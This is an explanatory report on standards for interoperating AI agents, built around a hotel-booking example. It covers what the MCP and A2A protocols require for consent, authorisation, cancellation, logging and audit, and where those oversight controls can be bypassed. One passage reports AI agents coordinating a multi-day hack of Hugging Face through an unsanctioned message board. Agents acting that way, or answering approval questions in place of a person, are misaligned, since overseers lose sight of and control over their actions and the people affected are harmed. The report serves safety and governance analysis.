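# Who Will Set Safety-Relevant Standards for Interoperating AI Agents

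## AI agents, their shared protocols, and three routes to a standard

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. Most agents in 2026 run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot can recommend a hotel, but an agent can also search for one, compare prices and book the room. The model chooses each step based on the result of the previous one.

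Developers usually tune an agent to one kind of task, as Rosenberg and Jennings (2025) note in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's core protocols. An agent that receives a request outside its specialty has to hand the work to another agent, which may well belong to a different company.

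The handover works only if both programs format their messages the same way. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) defines a protocol as a standardised set of rules for the format and exchange of data between systems. An agent protocol sets such rules for the messages that agents exchange with tools, users or other agents. It makes systems interoperable, which means that systems from different makers can work together without code written for each pair.

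A shared specification reduces the number of connectors an industry has to write. Suppose 50 travel programs want to deal with 1,000 hotels. If every pair needs its own connecting code, the industry has to write 50,000 connectors. If all 1,050 parties follow one specification, each writes its own side once. *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that engineers in finance and supply chains repeatedly had to write separate connectors for each pair. Its publisher, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), is a consortium under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The AAIF has an interest in describing the problem this way, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on its account.

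It now hosts the two protocols that matter most for what follows. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent find another and delegate a task to it. An agent that calls a tool decides the steps itself and has the tool carry out one of them, while an agent that delegates to another agent lets it decide the steps. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) says the remote agent "owns its execution".

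### One booking from start to end

A traveller asks a travel company's agent (the "travel program") to book two nights in Lisbon for at most €300. The hotel has its own agent, from a different maker.

The travel program first fetches the hotel's agent card, a file at a fixed address on the hotel's website. The card identifies the agent and describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). At this stage the travel company holds all the controls. Its engineers can log every card the program fetches and restrict the program to hotels they have checked, and the traveller can still close the app.

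Next the travel program sends a message with the dates and the budget. The hotel's agent normally responds by opening a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a state such as "submitted" or "working". The travel company can follow the task by asking for its state at intervals. If the hotel's agent supports it, the company can also hold a connection open for live updates or have notifications sent to an address of its own. It sees the task's state, messages and results, but not the hotel agent's tools, memory, model or plan. For a simple request, the hotel's agent may reply with a single message instead of opening a task, which leaves the travel company with no task to follow.

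The travel company has less power to stop a task than to watch it. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, its program can request cancellation, but the hotel's system determines whether the task stops. The specification states that "success is not guaranteed", because the task may already have finished or the hotel's system may not support cancellation at that point.

Suppose the only free room costs €320. The hotel's agent changes the task's state to "input required" and sends a question. This is the natural point for the traveller to step in, but the travel company's program may answer the question itself instead of passing it on. The hotel would struggle to tell which happened, because A2A messages carry one of two role labels, "user" or "agent", and the sender on the client's side may itself be an agent. A reply labelled "user" may come from a person who considered the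 extra €20, or a model may have generated it without the traveller's input.

If the traveller agrees, the hotel's agent calls a payment tool through MCP. The call involves three pieces of software: a host (the hotel's application, which contains the model), a client (a connector inside the host) and a server (the service that offers the payment tool). The travel company cannot see this call, because A2A does not cover what the remote agent does internally. The hotel can see and block it. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July 2026 version, describes two ways to do this. Web requests must now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can refuse a charge without reading the rest of the message. The payment server can also reply that it needs something first, such as a confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. The payment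 provider can also decline the charge.

Under a principle in the Model Context Protocol specification, hosts must obtain explicit user consent before they invoke any tool. This seems to fit this step, but it is unclear who the user is. The host belongs to the hotel, where perhaps no employee is watching it, and the traveller is two companies away. To ask the traveller, the hotel's agent would have to put the A2A task back into "input required", and the travel program would have to show the question on a screen. Each company can choose whether to build its part of this process.

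Finally, the hotel's agent returns a booking confirmation and marks the task "completed". After that, a request to cancel the task returns an error. A traveller who changes their mind must start a new request and may not get a refund.

No single party could see the whole process. The traveller saw what the travel program displayed, the travel company saw the A2A exchange, and the payment provider saw one charge. The hotel saw the most, but it could not see whether a person had agreed to the price.

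### What a safety requirement would look like in this booking

An oversight requirement is a rule that lets people see, approve, stop or later reconstruct what an agent does. For example, one rule might require the traveller to approve the final price before any tool charges the card. Another might require both companies to log every message and tool call under the same task number, so that someone can later find out why the traveller paid twice.

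A containment requirement is a rule that limits what an agent can reach, spend, change or pass on to another agent. The hotel's agent might be allowed to charge this card once, for no more than €320, or forbidden to forward the traveller's passport number to the airport-taxi agent it hires along the way. The spending cap works even when nobody is awake, provided that software enforces it, whereas the approval rule needs a person who reads the question before pressing yes. Real systems will often combine the two, for instance by letting the agent spend freely up to a limit and requiring the traveller's approval above it.

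Such rules are safety standards, which specify what the parties must prevent or record. Interface standards instead specify message formats, such as the fields a task has, the states it can be in, and what a cancellation request contains. People who study standards often treat the two separately. For example, in *How Many Standards in a Laptop (and Other Empirical Questions)*, Biddle, White and Woods (2010) counted a laptop's interoperability standards but excluded standards for safety, quality and environmental performance.

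A single agent protocol specification can contain both interface rules and safety requirements. The A2A specification lets a server, such as a hotel's, list between 1 and 100 tasks per page, and the same passage requires the server to show a client only the tasks it is authorised to see. The page size is purely an interface rule, while the access restriction is a containment requirement because it keeps a rival travel company from paging through the hotel's bookings. A2A also defines a precise format and named errors for cancellation requests but doesn't guarantee that the work will stop, so it provides an interface for oversight without the matching requirement. MCP's specification puts its message format and consent principles on a single page, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

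That concession follows from what happens when each kind of rule is broken. If the hotel's agent sends the payment tool a malformed message, the tool cannot process it and the booking fails, so everyone who wants the booking has a reason to get the format right. If the agent skips the approval, nothing breaks, because the message it sends next can be identical to one sent after an approval. Parties who want to trade will therefore mostly follow the interface part of a specification without outside enforcement, but much of the safety part depends on someone outside the exchange who has a reason to check.

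Engineers can shrink this gap by turning a safety requirement into something the receiving software can test. Jones and Blount give the example of a restaurant's agent that orders ingredients over A2A, while another protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), adds verifiable proof that the purchase was authorised. A payment service could reject any charge that arrives without this proof, just as it would reject a malformed message. However, proof of authorisation does not show that the traveller understood the terms. AP2's proof is also an optional extension to A2A, so parties can ignore it and still conform to the core protocol. It constrains a booking only if one side refuses to deal without it.

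### Who writes standards, and how they win

A specification is a document that anyone can publish, and it can become a standard by three routes. The first is market adoption, in which most people come to use the specification and it becomes a de facto standard without any body deciding on it. The second is through a consortium, a group of firms or individuals without official recognition from governments, which agrees on a text and promotes it. The third is through a formal standards body, which is recognized by governments or treaties and issues the standard. Examples include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

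The division draws on the work of the lawyer Brad Biddle, a co-author of the laptop count. *No Standard for Standards* (Biddle, 2017) offers a framework for the "bewildering variety" of ways in which technology standards arise, and sorts the organisations behind them into single companies, consortia and formal standards development organisations. Biddle explains in *Linux Foundation is Eating the World* that formal organisations have some direct or indirect governmental authority to create standards, and that a body with this authority is by definition not a consortium. He admits that the distinction is less clear in practice, since some large consortia look much like formal bodies and some small formal bodies look like industry clubs.

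MCP began in the single-company group. It was an internal Anthropic project before its release (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), and Anthropic owned it for its first year. By the same test, A2A also began in this group, with Google as its owner.

Biddle lists the IETF among the consortia because governments have no formal role in it and no reserved seats, and Bucknall and colleagues put it there alongside the AAIF. A newcomer might take the IETF for an arm of government or a treaty organisation because its specifications run the internet. It has no membership, any interested individual may join a working group, and decisions rest on rough consensus. The AAIF, by contrast, reserves most of its leadership seats for representatives of a few large companies, so calling a body a consortium does not establish who makes its decisions.

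Biddle, White and Woods identified 251 interoperability standards in a laptop and suspected that the true number was nearer 500. Of the 251, consortia had produced 112, formal bodies 90 and single companies 49. The count is old and gives a minor connector the same weight as a major network protocol, but it is still decent evidence that formal bodies have no monopoly on the standards that make computers work together. It does not show who writes the safety rules, because the study excluded them from the start.

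Biddle's groups describe who writes a specification, while the three routes describe how it gains acceptance, and one specification can pass through several routes. Biddle observes that technologies often reach formal bodies only after consortia have developed them and the market has accepted them. If agent protocols follow this pattern, the routes will be more like successive stages than competitors, and a formal body would receive a protocol that thousands of companies had already built into their products. The stage at which someone adds a requirement for approval or a spending limit may then matter as much as which body finally issues the standard.

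MCP and A2A have already covered part of that path.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP | Agentic AI Foundation |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, a competitor, starts to support MCP across its products | Bucknall and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Google releases A2A | Ghumare |
| June 2025 | Google donates A2A to the Linux Foundation | Ghumare |
| August 2025 | IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merges into A2A | Agentic AI Foundation |
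| December 2025 | The Linux Foundation forms the AAIF, and Anthropic donates MCP to it | Agentic AI Foundation |
| March 2026 | A2A reaches version 1.0, its first stable specification | Agentic AI Foundation |
| July 2026 | MCP's maintainers publish a major revision in which each request stands alone | Model Context Protocol |
| August 2026 | A2A moves into the AAIF | Agentic AI Foundation |

Google controlled A2A alone for about two months, and Anthropic controlled MCP alone for about thirteen. By the end of 2025, no single company controlled either protocol, and both have been in the same consortium since August 2026. Formal standards bodies, including the ITU, have also begun work but have not displaced either protocol.

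The first question is which route will bring agents from different makers onto common protocols: the market settling on them, a consortium holding its members together, or a formal body issuing a standard that others then follow. The second is how each route would affect the rules in the Lisbon booking. The traveller's approval, the shared log, the spending cap and the ban on passing on the passport number could each become a requirement for every agent, or remain good advice that a hotel's programmer is free to ignore.

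## What it means for a safety requirement to be mandatory

A requirement can be mandatory in four senses, and people often confuse them when arguing about agent protocols. It is textually mandatory if the specification uses MUST rather than SHOULD or MAY. It is technically mandatory if the other side's software rejects messages that violate it. It is commercially mandatory if violating it means losing access to customers, a registry or a payment network. It is legally mandatory if violating it leads to a penalty or liability.

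Suppose a rule requires the traveller to approve the price before the hotel's agent charges the card, and the agent skips the approval. If the rule is only textual, the hotel's programmer has departed from a document and nothing else happens. If it is technical, the charge fails, but the hotel can ask the traveller for approval and send a corrected charge a minute later. If it is commercial, the payment network drops the hotel, so tomorrow's bookings fail too. If it is legal, the hotel may owe a fine or damages, perhaps two years after the trip.

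### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

MCP takes its capitalised keywords from the IETF. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually known as RFC 2119, defines them. MUST marks an absolute requirement of the specification. SHOULD allows an implementer to ignore an item for valid reasons, after understanding and weighing the consequences. MAY marks an item as optional.

The definition of MAY also requires software that includes an option to be ready to work with software that omits it, except for whatever the option itself provides, which is awkward for safety features. If proof of approval is a MAY, a payment service that rejects everyone who lacks the proof is arguably breaking the spirit of the specification.

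Bradner also restricts MUST to requirements that are needed for interoperation or that limit potentially harmful behaviour, and warns against using it to impose a particular method. This still allows many safety requirements. An author may write that a person MUST approve a large payment, but probably may not specify which screen the person has to see.

Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, confined the key words' special meanings to words in all capitals, so a lower-case "must" is ordinary English. Bucknall and colleagues quote MCP's principle that users "must explicitly consent" to data access and operations, where "must" is in lower case. But Leiba adds that text can bind implementers without any keyword, so whether the consent principle binds them is open to argument.

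Even a capitalised MUST often comes with a condition. Yang, Bai and Lu's *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) sorted the 275 clauses of a mid-2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It found that 138 contained no MUST, 78 contained a MUST that applied only in certain situations, and 59 (21.5%) contained one that always applied. The paper groups the conditional clauses with the optional ones, because a developer can avoid the condition. This goes a little far, since some conditions are hard to avoid in practice, but others can be avoided. For example, MCP's *Authorization* (2026), a page of the current specification, makes supporting authorisation optional, but requires a server that does support it to refuse an invalid or expired access token, the digital pass that a client presents with each request.

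### Each sense without the others

A specification can include a requirement that the software implementing it doesn't enforce. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 version of MCP with the official Python and TypeScript software kits, the ready-made code on which many developers build their MCP programs. It confirmed 13 constraints that the Python kit failed to enforce and 19 that the TypeScript kit failed to enforce. For example, the Python kit accepted 1001 in a field that must hold a number between 0 and 1. The project's own conformance tests did not detect any of these failures, and both kits passed all 42 checks.

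The team then sent malformed web addresses in two descriptive fields to 32 public servers, from providers including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Every server accepted both. A bad icon address is unlikely to do much harm, and the servers did better when the error was in a request they had to act on. Of the 21 that could handle the request, 15 rejected it outright. Developers seem to check what their own service depends on, regardless of what the specification requires.

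Conversely, a rule can be technically mandatory for an agent even though no text obliges the server to impose it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) permits but does not require a server to request more input before it completes a call. If the payment server requests a confirmation and the hotel's agent sends none, the charge does not go through.

Bucknall and colleagues take an example of a commercially enforced rule from the early web. HTTP did not require encryption, and most sites went without it for two decades, but the payment card industry's rules made financial sites use HTTPS, the encrypted version.

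A requirement can also be mandatory in law alone. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. From then on, a high-risk system that doesn't allow this recording will break the law, even though all its messages will still go through. Conversely, the paper points out that a MUST in a draft IETF specification creates no legal duty.

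### What the other party can check

Only requirements that are mandatory in the technical sense are enforced automatically on each message, without anyone investigating. A requirement can be mandatory in this sense only if it is checkable, meaning that the receiver can tell whether the sender complied from the message and from records it already trusts.

A charge sent without the traveller's approval can be identical to one sent with it, so the payment server has to accept both or refuse both, however good its software is. A receiver can check a rule only when following it puts something into the message that a rule-breaker could not have produced.

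A valid credential passes this test because only its issuer can sign it. So does a signed delegation, in which the travel company confirms that this agent may book this room on its behalf. A traveller's understanding of the price does not pass, because a traveller who never read the price sends the same approval as one who did. Log retention also fails, because a hotel that deletes its log every night sends the same messages as one that keeps it. Obedience to stop commands fails too, because an agent that will ignore a stop command looks the same as one that will obey until somebody sends one.

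What does a MUST achieve when it applies to something uncheckable? Let *c* be what a company saves by skipping the rule once, *L* what it loses if someone catches it, and *p* the probability that someone does. A company that cares only about money will comply when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose each skipped approval is worth 50 cents to the hotel, because some travellers who see the final price change their minds, and the penalty is €10,000. The hotel complies if *p*, its chance of having to pay the penalty for a skipped approval, is above 1 in 20,000. The receiving software cannot detect the breach, so it does not raise *p*. If nobody else checks, *p* is zero, and no penalty, however large, gives the hotel a reason to comply with a requirement marked MUST. An audit can be quite light and still deter breaches, as long as the penalty is heavy and someone collects it.

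Companies sometimes comply with a safety requirement even when it isn't profitable, because many programmers follow a specification as a matter of course or use a software development kit that does it for them. Some breaches are also discovered without an auditor, for example when a traveller complains about a €320 charge on a card statement. But complaints reveal only the breaches that harm someone who notices. A MUST that nobody audits therefore mostly influences companies that would also have followed a SHOULD, and doesn't change the behaviour of the companies that made the rule necessary.

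### Four requirements put to the test

A spending limit is the easiest requirement to enforce, but only if it is sent with the charge. *Provable Authority* (2026) argues that it ordinarily isn't, because separate systems control who may spend, with whose approval and up to what amount, and the instruction that reaches the payment network doesn't include those controls. The payment provider sees a charge of €320 but not the traveller's €300 limit. The paper presents a protocol from the company ChainIT, which has an interest in finding such a gap.

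The remedy is a signed permission that allows one charge of at most €320 to this hotel. The payment server then compares the charge with the limit. A limit on total spending is harder to enforce. If the permission covers €320 in all, and the hotel's agent and the airport-taxi agent each spend €200 through different payment providers, each provider sees only a charge below the limit. Only a party that handles every charge, such as the bank that issued the card, can track the total.

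Only part of a human approval step can be checked. *PCM* (2026) describes a message format in which agents attach evidence to their claims. It proves that, except with negligible probability, an approval that passes the format's check came from a named person who answered "approve" to a request about that exact tool call. A separate signing program must create the records, and an agent's own report does not count as proof. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a similar check, under which permission to send one email to Alice does not cover a different recipient or changed text.

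The outcome here depends on who writes the record. In a teaching example that Zhao invented, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, but the log of the server that issues permissions has no matching entry. The firm's policy required such an entry, so if the server's log is complete, that one email contradicts the claim.

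According to Zhao, even perfect records cannot show what the approver understood. The *PCM* proof also assumes that the person's login is genuine. If a traveller gives an assistant program the password, the signer treats the program's approvals as the traveller's own.

The stop command does worst. Suppose the travel program has engaged the hotel's agent, which has engaged the taxi agent, and the traveller cancels the trip. All three have to stop, and the first two also have to pass the command on. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an organisation can no longer control the whole system on its own once other organisations' agents are involved. The travel company directly controls only the first agent. If each of the three does its part 95% of the time, independently of the others, the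 whole chain stops about 86% of the time.

The travel company could demand a signed receipt from the taxi agent to prove that the stop command arrived, but the agent could still carry on. A more promising design replaces the command with a permission token that expires after five minutes unless the travel company renews it. The company can then stop the chain by no longer renewing the token. Any payment server that follows MCP's authorisation rules has to refuse the token once it expires, whether or not the hotel's agent passed on a message to stop.

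This replaces an oversight requirement that nobody can check with a containment requirement that the payment server can check. The drawbacks are that the taxi agent's permission has to depend on the travel company's, the agents can still spend for up to five minutes, and an expired token will not call back a taxi already on the road. It also does not show that any agent has stopped working. To test that, someone has to run drills in which they send an unannounced stop command during a test booking and watch what happens.

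An activity log can't be checked during the exchange, but it is fairly easy to audit afterwards if other parties keep records too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes an insurance scheme that stores checkpoints, each with the number of log entries so far and a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if any entry changes. If the hotel rewrites entry 40 after a checkpoint at entry 50, the hashes no longer match. But the checkpoints won't reveal a charge the hotel never logged, because the hash of an incomplete log is still valid.

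Zhao has the auditor look for missing entries by comparing the log, in both directions, with an independent record that every relevant action must reach. For the Lisbon booking, that record could be the payment provider's list of charges and the travel company's copy of the A2A messages. Steps that the hotel's agent took entirely inside the hotel's own systems would not appear in either, so an auditor would have to trust the hotel's account of them.

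| Requirement | Textual | Technical | Commercial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Yes | Yes, if a signed permission carries the limit; a total needs one party that sees every charge | Yes, using payment records | Yes |
| Human approval | Yes | For proof that a named person approved this charge, but not that they understood it | Yes for the proof; understanding needs tests with real users | Yes, with the same difficulty over understanding |
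| Stop command through three agents | Yes | Only indirectly, when tools refuse expired permissions | Yes, with unannounced drills | Yes, but a court has to work out which company failed |
| Activity log | Yes | No, because a missing entry does not show in the messages | Yes, with audits against other parties' records | Yes, with the same audits |

Anyone can write MUST in all four rows, so the number of MUSTs in a protocol is a poor measure of how much safety it delivers. A single well-placed check by a payment server may improve safety more than a page of them.

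### Agents that leave the protocol

Protocol rules bind only agents that use the protocol. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident. A rule about the contents of A2A messages would not have applied to anything on that board.

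Companies, like agents, can leave a protocol. Bucknall and colleagues note that anyone who implements a protocol can deviate from it, and that its power comes from network effects, the gain each user gets when others use it too, rather than from a mandate.

A protocol can still set what the receiving side accepts. Agents can plan wherever they like, but to charge the traveller's card they have to send the charge to a system that can process it. If the payment server refuses every charge without a valid permission, that requirement binds the agents wherever and in whatever format they agreed on the charge. The server's owner has its own reasons to follow the requirement.

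This works only where four conditions hold. First, the harmful act has to pass through a receiver. Much of what agents could do to one another's data does not: if the hotel's agent posts the traveller's passport number on a message board, no payment server is involved. Second, the receiver has to perform the check, and the 32 public servers in the *MCPGuard* test show how easily a check can be missing. Third, the agents must not hold a stolen permission that is still valid. Fourth, every other route into the system needs an equivalent check, because an agent that opens the hotel's ordinary website in a browser and types in a card number never reaches the MCP server.

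## What today's agent protocols require about oversight and containment

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) says every implementation MUST support the message format, version negotiation, and the patterns that requests and answers follow. Everything else, including the authorisation system, is optional (MAY). An MCP server MUST reject a request that omits its protocol version, but the core specification does not require it to reject a charge that the traveller never approved.

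The table compares the July 2026 version of MCP with version 1.0 of A2A. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do.

| Matter | MCP, July 2026 | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Optional; web-based implementations SHOULD use MCP's own system | Servers must authenticate callers, but a card may list no security scheme |
| Authorisation | Servers with tools MUST have access controls; the token system is optional | Servers must authorise operations; the method is up to them |
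| User consent | A lower-case "must" in general; SHOULD for confirmation prompts; MUST for proxy servers | No general rule |
| Limits on delegation | Servers that use the token system MUST NOT accept or pass on tokens meant for others | Left to each deployment |
| Signed descriptions | None in the core; names are self-reported | Optional signature on the agent card |
| Logging | Clients SHOULD log tool use | No tamper-evident log; an optional extension adds identifiers that link records |
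| Cancelling a long task | In an optional extension | Defined in the core, with no guarantee of success |
| Escalation to a person | A person SHOULD be able to refuse tool calls; servers MAY request input | An agent can pause for input or authorisation, but a program may answer |

### Who may call, and with what permission

The strictest safety rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) apply only to servers that have opted into its authorisation system. According to MCP's authorisation page, web-based implementations SHOULD follow that system. Programs that use STDIO, a direct channel between programs on one machine, SHOULD NOT follow it and should take credentials from their environment instead. Clients and servers MAY also agree on their own method.

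A server that opts in MUST check that each token names it as the intended recipient, and MUST NOT accept or forward any other token. If the payment server in the Lisbon booking relies on a currency-exchange service, it has to obtain a separate token for that service rather than pass along the hotel's. Otherwise a permission meant for one service could be passed down a chain of companies the hotel has never heard of. This rule is the closest either core comes to limiting delegation, and the receiver can check it on every message. But it restricts only where a token may go, not what the hotel's agent may spend or which other agents it may hire.

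Tokens carry scopes, which are labels for permitted operations, such as "files:read". Clients SHOULD request only the scopes they need. If a call needs scopes the token lacks, the server SHOULD refuse it and list the missing scopes, and a client acting for a user SHOULD then request a token that includes them. The page recommends including the earlier scopes in the new request so that the client doesn't lose permissions it still needs. As a result, an agent's permissions tend to grow during a long job, and no step in this process removes any before the token expires.

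A2A looks stricter about authentication. The A2A Protocol's pre-1.0 text requires servers to authenticate every incoming request, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* describes the same duty under version 1.0. But specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists security schemes among the card's optional fields, and it is unclear what a server that declares none must check. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that a card can also set different permissions for each skill, so the hotel's agent could let anyone look up prices but require a special permission to book.

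The hotel can authenticate the travel program and still not know whether the traveller allowed the program to spend €320. Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?*, a vendor's glossary, warns against assuming that A2A passes on a user's permissions. Each deployment has to establish and check them through its own systems.

The optional signature on an agent card lets a client confirm that the card came from the domain it claims. This makes the hotel harder to impersonate, but doesn't show that its agent is safe or reliable. In MCP's core, programs report their own names and versions, which, according to the overview, should not be relied on for security decisions. A server that uses the authorisation system can get more information about a client, partly because the registration method now preferred in MCP identifies the client by a web address.

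### Consent, in three strengths

A June 2026 draft of MCP's July version still contains the consent principle, with its lower-case "must", and the statement that the protocol cannot enforce it. The draft then lists five recommendations for implementers under a single SHOULD. The first is to build consent flows into their applications, so the draft only recommends the work needed to carry out the principle.

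The Model Context Protocol's tools page recommends that a person always be able to deny tool calls. Clients SHOULD request confirmation before sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, which gives a traveller a chance to notice that a passport number is about to be sent. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs. The rate limit is a containment requirement because it keeps an agent stuck in a loop from making thousands of bookings. But the page gives no number, so a server's operator could set the limit too high to prevent this and still claim to comply.

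The mandatory requirements in this list (marked MUST) apply to the server, which receives requests from unknown callers and whose operator already has reasons to be careful. The client, which is the program that could prompt the user, is given only recommendations (marked SHOULD).

One consent rule, in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Security Best Practices*, uses a capitalised MUST. It applies to proxy servers, which stand between MCP clients and another company's service. An attacker who exploits a badly built proxy can get into that service as the user. To prevent this, the proxy MUST keep a registry of the clients each user has approved, check it before seeking access to the other service, and show a consent page that names the client and lists the permissions it wants. MCP's maintainers can evidently write a firm consent rule when they can identify the attack, the program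 responsible and the record that program has to keep. However, the rule requires consent to connect a client, but not to each action the client takes afterwards.

Servers can also turn away clients that cannot put a server's questions to a user during a call. Clients have to declare whether they support this, along with their other features. If a payment server needs it and the client has not declared it, the server MUST return an error listing what is missing. In Model Context Protocol's release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase looks forward to confirming a new project's cost, or a query that would delete data, before a tool acts. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* notes that servers may now prompt users only while handling a client's request, so a question should always relate to something the user's software started.

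A client can declare the feature and then let a model answer, which is the same weakness as with A2A's questions in the Lisbon booking. A2A agents can also stop mid-task to request authorisation, but that pause does not ensure that a person responds. Tyk's *A2A protocol* lists six operations for messages and tasks: send, send with live updates, get, list, cancel and subscribe. Cancel can stop work, but none of the six sends a decision to a person.

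### Finding, stopping and recording a task

Long-running jobs in MCP use a feature called Tasks, which the July revision moved from the experimental part of the core into an extension. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification* (Reyes, 2026) places the cancel request for these jobs in the extension too. The redesign also removed the request that listed tasks (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). An overseer who has lost a task's identifier can no longer use that request to find the task, which makes it hard to stop. A2A still has a list operation.

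The July version also deprecated Logging, which sent a server's messages to the client during a request. This weakens oversight less than it may seem to, because Logging did not provide a protected audit record. *Key Changes* suggests that developers instead write to the program's error output or use OpenTelemetry, a widely used toolkit for monitoring software. MCP now reserves fields for OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers, which can help two companies match their records of the same request. Programs don't have to send these identifiers, but any they do send MUST follow a standard format.

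Another deprecated feature, Roots, let a client tell a server which folders to work in. Losing it does little harm to containment because it was only advisory. IntuitionLabs points out that restricting a server to certain folders requires controls on the computer itself and authorisation checks on the server.

Rival companies can use A2A because it hides each agent's inner workings, but this also causes its difficulty with records. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that it also makes it harder to find faults and assign liability. They expect real deployments to need richer audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

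### What happens to a safety feature in an extension

As with AP2's proof of authorisation, parties can ignore any extension and still conform to the core protocol. In MCP, each side lists the extensions it supports, and an extension takes effect only if both sides support it. Extensions are off by default, and MCP's rules let software kit makers choose which ones to include. In A2A, an agent declares an extension on its card under a web address, and the client activates it by naming that address in a header. A2A forbids extensions from offering a way around an agent's main security controls, so in principle they can add safeguards but not remove them.

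Suppose a working group writes an MCP extension that requires signed proof of the traveller's approval with every charge. MCP requires extension authors to use the same key words as the core specification, so its requirements might be marked MUST. They would still apply only to programs that had switched the extension on. A hotel could leave it off without breaking any rule and still advertise that it conforms to MCP.

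When a hotel without the approval extension sends a charge, the payment server MUST either fall back to core behaviour or reject the request under Model Context Protocol's negotiation rules. Falling back is harmless with MCP Apps, an extension that displays charts and forms inside a conversation, because the user can read plain text instead. With the approval extension, falling back means taking the money without proof. If 5% of the server's customers support the extension, rejecting everyone else would lose it 95% of its customers, so it will fall back unless the missing proofs cost it more than that. A rule placed in an extension is therefore optional until a card network, a large customer or a regulator makes accepting these charges more expensive than refusing them.

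MCP's rules allow a formal proposal to move an extension into the core. Until that happens, according to Arcade, a vendor, its authors can release breaking changes whenever they like, because the core maintainers approve only the first version. A company that demands a safety extension would be wise to specify the version.

### How the protocols measure up to outside lists

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, graded five protocols on six dimensions: membership, deliberation, voting, preservation of dissent, human escalation and audit. The protocols were MCP, A2A, IBM's ACP, the Agent Network Protocol (which routes messages between agents) and ERC-8004 (a set of registries on the Ethereum blockchain). They rated each protocol "supported", "partial" or "absent" on each dimension, based on what its specification defined, not on what developers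 could build on top of it.

Of the 30 grades, six were "partial", 24 were "absent" and none was "supported". Human escalation was absent from all five protocols. Audit was partial in MCP and ERC-8004 and absent in the other three.

These results are less damning than they look, because Kang and Diponegoro were asking whether groups of agents could govern themselves, for example by voting on whether a system design complies with the rules. Of the six dimensions, only escalation and audit bear directly on oversight, and none covers MCP's token rules, its strongest containment feature. ACP had already merged into A2A. Kang works for a vendor, DoiT International, but the grades are based on published specifications that anyone can read.

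The grade for human escalation is harsh by the paper's own criteria. A protocol earns "partial" if it covers a subset of the dimension, which here includes both conditions and mechanisms for sending decisions to human authority. MCP lets a server request user input, which provides a mechanism without the conditions. Kang and Diponegoro discuss this feature but dismiss it as ordinary user input because it does not route a group's decisions to a person with authority. For the Lisbon booking, "partial" seems fairer, because the traveller needs to see a question about an extra €20.

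MCP's audit grade, however, may now be too high. The paper graded the November 2025 version, partly on the basis of sessions, which kept track of a connection across several requests, but the July revision removed sessions.

Extensions may not fill the gaps. Kang and Diponegoro observe that A2A's extension system could carry all six dimensions, but they found no proposed extension that did so after more than six months. None of the four official example extensions they examined addresses governance. The closest, Traceability, adds identifiers that link records across systems but doesn't protect those records from tampering.

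*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides criteria more closely related to oversight and containment. It describes three functions for technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents: attributing actions to particular agents or people, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm.

The protocols are most useful for shaping interactions, because they are built to pass messages between agents and a company can place a gateway in the path to inspect or block calls. They also support some attribution through tokens and signed cards. Chan and colleagues also want certification, meaning evidence that an agent has the properties claimed for it, but a signature on a card shows only who made the claim.

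The protocols are weakest on detection and remedy. Chan and colleagues propose incident reports and rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, but neither MCP's core nor A2A's defines a format for incident reports or an operation for rollbacks. If the hotel's agent charges the traveller twice, both protocols can deliver the duplicate charge, but the hotel and the card company would have to handle the refund.

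### How many servers require authentication

Authentication in MCP is optional, so server owners' practices matter more than the specification's text. Hyrax (2026), a vendor, reports that 91.5% of servers were not running MCP's authorisation layer when the July version came out. It gives no sample or method, so the figure is weak evidence. Hyrax also says the layer has been mandatory for web-based servers since November 2025, but the July text marks authorisation as optional.

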